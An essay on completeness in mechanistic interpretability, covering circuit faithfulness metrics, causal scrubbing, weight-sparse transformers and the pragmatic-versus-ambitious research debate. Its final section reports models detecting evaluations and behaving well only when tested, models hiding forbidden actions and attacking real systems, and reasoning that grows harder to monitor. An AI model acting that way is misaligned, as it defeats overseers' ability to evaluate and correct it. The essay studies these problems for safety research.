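8. What did the researchers leave out or hold fixed, such as MLPs, attention patterns or error terms, and how much of the behaviour depends on it?

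Few papers answer all eight questions. An explanation that leaves out an operation is only a sketch of the mechanism, but if its components can be found just as readily in an untrained network, there may be no mechanism to describe.

### The printout that leaves nothing out

A printout of the network's weights and code could answer most of these questions. Like the single gigantic function that Millière and Buckner imagine, the printout leaves nothing out. It contains no filler terms, and someone could use it to predict every failure and the result of any intervention.

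In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to give a continuous causal chain from input to output, with no unexplained gaps. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. A complete printout of the network's computation would pass all these tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that this isn't enough for understanding, and compare a researcher who has the weights to a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe. They conclude that understanding also requires compression, a shorter description from which one can recover the observations and predict new ones.

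The argument can be set out like this:

1. The weights and code describe every causal step from input to output.
2. If a complete explanation were simply one that leaves out no step, the weights and code would be a complete explanation.
3. But having them does not tell us why the network gives one answer and not another.
4. So a complete explanation must also select the steps that matter to the question, and describe them compactly enough to show what different cases have in common.

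One could object to the third step that the printout may explain everything, and people are too slow to take it in, as Craver thinks they would be with an ideally complete description.

The printout is still not ideally complete in Craver's sense, because an ideally complete explanation includes only what is relevant to the phenomenon. Most of a language model's weights have nothing to do with closing a quotation mark, for example, and even a reader with unlimited memory would need to be told which ones do. Selecting the relevant parts is therefore part of the explanation.

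Compression seems more like such a concession, though not entirely. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 is accurate and complete, but it doesn't show, as a rule about adding angles does, that 100 + 50 and 101 + 49 give the same answer for the same reason. A shorter description can therefore state a pattern that the longer one leaves the reader to find. It also has to be the right kind of short description, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it.

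### Is more detail better?

Philosophers of biology have also argued about how much detail an explanation needs. *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (Levy and Bechtel, 2013) defends explanations that leave out nearly everything about the parts and keep the pattern of connections. For example, suppose that gene X switches on genes Y and Z, but Z also needs Y's product before it will start. A brief signal from X ends before enough of Y's product has built up, so Z stays off. A longer signal turns Z on. We can explain how this arrangement filters out short pulses without describing the proteins' chemistry, because other proteins with similar timing would do the same.

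Craver and Kaplan (2020) argue in *Are More Details Better?* that we explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that the complete explanation contains all and only the factors that make a difference to that contrast. Other things being equal, an explanation gains force with each relevant detail added, but not with irrelevant ones. Craver and Kaplan therefore reject critics' reading of mechanists like Craver as believing that every added detail improves an explanation, which would make Levy and Bechtel's example a mere sketch.

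This settles much of the dispute, since the chemistry of the proteins helps explain why the delay lasts ten minutes rather than five, but not why a long pulse gets through and a short one doesn't. Similarly, if we ask why a network wrote a double quotation mark rather than a single one, the sign of one activation may be enough. If we ask why it gave the double mark a probability of 98% rather than 90%, we need the size of that activation and of everything else that feeds into the score. The length of even an ideally complete explanation therefore depends on the contrast, and a paper that doesn't name one can't claim to be complete. Pragmatic completeness is a weaker standard that also lets researchers leave out relevant factors the person asking doesn't need.

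Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a harder problem in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. Mechanists say that an explanation must describe causes, divide the system into its proper parts and choose the right level, but Franklin-Hall argues that their criteria don't rule out bad choices of parts and level. For example, we could crudely divide GPT-2 Small into its first six layers and its last six, and say that the first half turns the text into a vector and the second half turns the vector into a prediction. Both halves exist and affect the prediction, and experimenters can manipulate them. If we object that "turns into" is a filler term, somebody can replace it with the arithmetic of the six layers, which takes us back to the printout.

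Researchers need a criterion outside the checklist to choose the level of description, and the best candidates seem to be compression and success on new inputs. More than one way of dividing the network may do well on both, as pluralists expect. The chain then has to be free of gaps only at the chosen level. For example, "the head copies the name" leaves no gap at the level of heads once researchers have said which position the head reads and what it adds to the scores, although it leaves out thousands of multiplications at the level of arithmetic.

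### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the first well-known attempt to measure how complete an explanation of a language model was. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced the task in which GPT-2 Small has to choose between Mary and John. The circuit it describes contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. These include heads that signal the repeated name, heads that copy the other name, backups for the copying heads, and two heads that make the right name less likely.

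Let F be the average lead of the right name's score over the wrong one's, M the whole model and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues calculated F(C) by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. They then set three criteria:

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

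Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is some K such that removing v as well as K changes F(C) noticeably.

The sets K are there because of redundancy. Suppose that heads a and b can each produce the answer alone, and that head c does nothing:

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No; without a, the model still works but the circuit doesn't | Yes |
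| a and b | Yes | Yes | Yes; b matters once a has gone |
| a, b and c | Yes | Yes | No; c never matters |

Someone who measured only faithfulness would accept all three circuits, and would probably prefer the first because it is the smallest.

The real circuit's lead was 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's 3.56. The circuit also did fairly well on minimality, but it did worse on completeness. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues could test only some. The model and the circuit differed only slightly when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found a set whose removal left the model and the circuit 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original lead. Something outside the circuit must therefore be able to perform much of the circuit's function. They reported this as a gap in their understanding.

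Later work made the 87% look less reliable. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores depend heavily on choices that papers often treat as minor. Researchers can ablate heads or the individual connections between them, and they can replace the original activations with averages or with activations from another prompt. Each choice in effect tests the circuit on a different task, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of the ablation.

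*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on sentences in which both names occur twice. An algorithm that avoids the repeated name should fail on these sentences because both names are repeated. GPT-2 Small still handled them, and so did the circuit, through a mechanism that the original account did not include. Wang and colleagues had found heads that matter, but their description of what the heads compute was too narrow. The three criteria could not have revealed this, because F depends on which heads are in the circuit, not on how anyone describes what they compute.

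### Testing the description as well as the circuit

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests the description. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each component computes and which components are irrelevant. The hypothesis implies that many inputs are interchangeable for a given component. If a component stores only whether a program opened a string with a single or a double quotation mark, its activation from one program should work equally well in any other program with the same kind of mark.

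The test makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits. It replaces the component's activation with one from a randomly chosen program that has the same kind of quotation mark, and it replaces everything supposedly irrelevant with activations from unrelated programs. Interchange interventions change a variable and check that the output changes as predicted, whereas here the variable keeps its value and the output should stay as it was. The usual score is

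loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_model is the network's normal loss and L_random its loss when its outputs are matched with the wrong inputs. If these are 0.1 and 0.7, and the loss after all the swaps is 0.16, the hypothesis recovers 90%.

If the component also encodes the type of bracket before the quotation mark, and later layers use that information, the swaps will mix up the bracket types and the loss will rise. Replacing irrelevant parts with their averages, as Wang and colleagues did, would not have shown this, because that method does not change the activations inside the circuit.

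Causal scrubbing can also miss two mistakes in a hypothesis if their effects on the average loss cancel out. And a hypothesis on which every detail of the input matters to every component permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss even though it simplifies nothing. An accuracy score therefore has to come with a measure of how much the explanation leaves out. In compact proofs, the length of the proof provides that measure.

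### Twelve nodes and nine connections

One way to get a shorter explanation is to train a network that is simpler to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to very few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

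The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each one, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with all the others frozen at their average values. A node is a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream, which is much smaller than the whole heads used as nodes in the name circuit. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

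The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

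This account has no filler terms left. The circuit does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen, and for the circuits in general, deleting the chosen nodes badly damages performance. The account is therefore nearly complete for the task. But the circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model, so the account explains little of what else these components do.

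Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This is an odd way to measure depth, and it should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly uses two closing brackets. After 40 tokens, the average for the same two brackets has fallen to 0.05, and the model should treat the nested list as a flat one. A stray bracket in a comment should do the opposite and make a flat list look nested. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the circuit.)

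Gao and colleagues made the sparse model fail with both tricks. Their explanation of the model therefore meets Craver's requirement that an explanation specify when the phenomenon will fail. Very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is a hint that dense models measure depth in a similar way, though any method that weakens over a long list would have the same fault.

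The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. The channels in their account of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the components they left out have another 1,217. They acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

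To relate sparse models to existing dense ones, they trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the quotation mark's type in the sparse model's activations and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line should end in a colon, worked less well. These results show that the dense model can use the translated change, but not that it has the same two-step circuit.

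*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines, one level lower, whether single weights have a describable role. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models did, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Explanations at this level would leave out very little, but there would be a great many of them.

### Ambitious and pragmatic research

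Interpretability teams disagree about whether to keep trying for complete explanations of large models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once compared the field's goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. The large teams have since tended to move away from that goal.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had given up complete reverse engineering in favour of problems where partial understanding already helps. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at detecting tests and behaved well in them. The researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, without having to find out how Sonnet recognises a test, and the rate rose to about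 8%. They had calculated the best such direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had produced nothing better for this purpose.

The example is a good one, but it still depends on mechanistic claims. The result is informative only if subtracting the direction made the model less aware of the test and did not simply make it behave worse. Google DeepMind's team calls verifying this a core difficulty. A researcher would want to know what else the direction affects and whether other directions of the same length have the same effect. These questions are on the checklist too, so using partial tools still requires a mechanistic explanation, though of a much smaller phenomenon.

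The team also gives reasons to think that complete explanations are out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, self-repair distorts the results of causal experiments, and models now work through long sequences of reasoning and tool use, which a graph of a single prediction can't cover. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and wants others to continue it.

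On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. The team used to aim at fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It changed mostly because of urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Tools that translate activations into text, like the one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, can already help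 with such questions, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

These are reasons to do something else first, and they would apply even if complete explanations were possible, as long as they took more than a year or two. *For mechanistic interpretability, very ambitious success looks something like*, a short post on an AI safety forum, gives a reason to doubt that anyone could use a complete explanation. It estimates that explaining a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The estimate assumes ten bits per word, which works out to one bit for every thousand parameters, so it already allows for a great deal of compression.

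To be certain of an answer drawn from only part of a complete explanation, a reader would have to know that nothing in the rest overrides it. For example, a backup attention head elsewhere in the model might take over as soon as the part under study stops working. This is a problem for the usual reply that nobody has to read the whole explanation, only the parts relevant to their question.

That point can also count in favour of ambition, because some questions are about the whole network. To show that a model has no hidden aim, researchers would have to rule one out everywhere, which a collection of partial findings can't do. They need much less to show that a model suspected a test on one occasion, since they only have to find the state responsible and check what it does. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the sparse models, argues that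 understanding a mechanism helps most when behaviour can't settle which of two hypotheses is true, for example whether or not a model is scheming. The essay compares the benefit to that of using a debugger, which lets a programmer look directly at what a program is doing, instead of inserting print statements and running the program again and again.

One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved little if they had pursued only work with a foreseeable use. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right, but we can't tell from either point whether understanding neural networks depends more on work without a foreseeable use or on small improvements.

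Some recent evidence is encouraging for the ambitious side. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that ordinary neurons are much more legible than the field has assumed. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network that provided much of the evidence for superposition. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could easily interpret at least 99% of them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that most neurons are now just as easy to interpret in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) describes a companion study in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. However, testingthewaters notes that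 nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this holds for those companies' unpublished architectures.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could do without transcoders and their error terms, and the question about real parts would be easy to answer. They would still have to describe the operations and how millions of legible neurons work together. Believing this is possible means accepting what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. The two regard mechanistic interpretability as intractable without it. Gao and colleagues, who have some of the best evidence for it in small models, acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".
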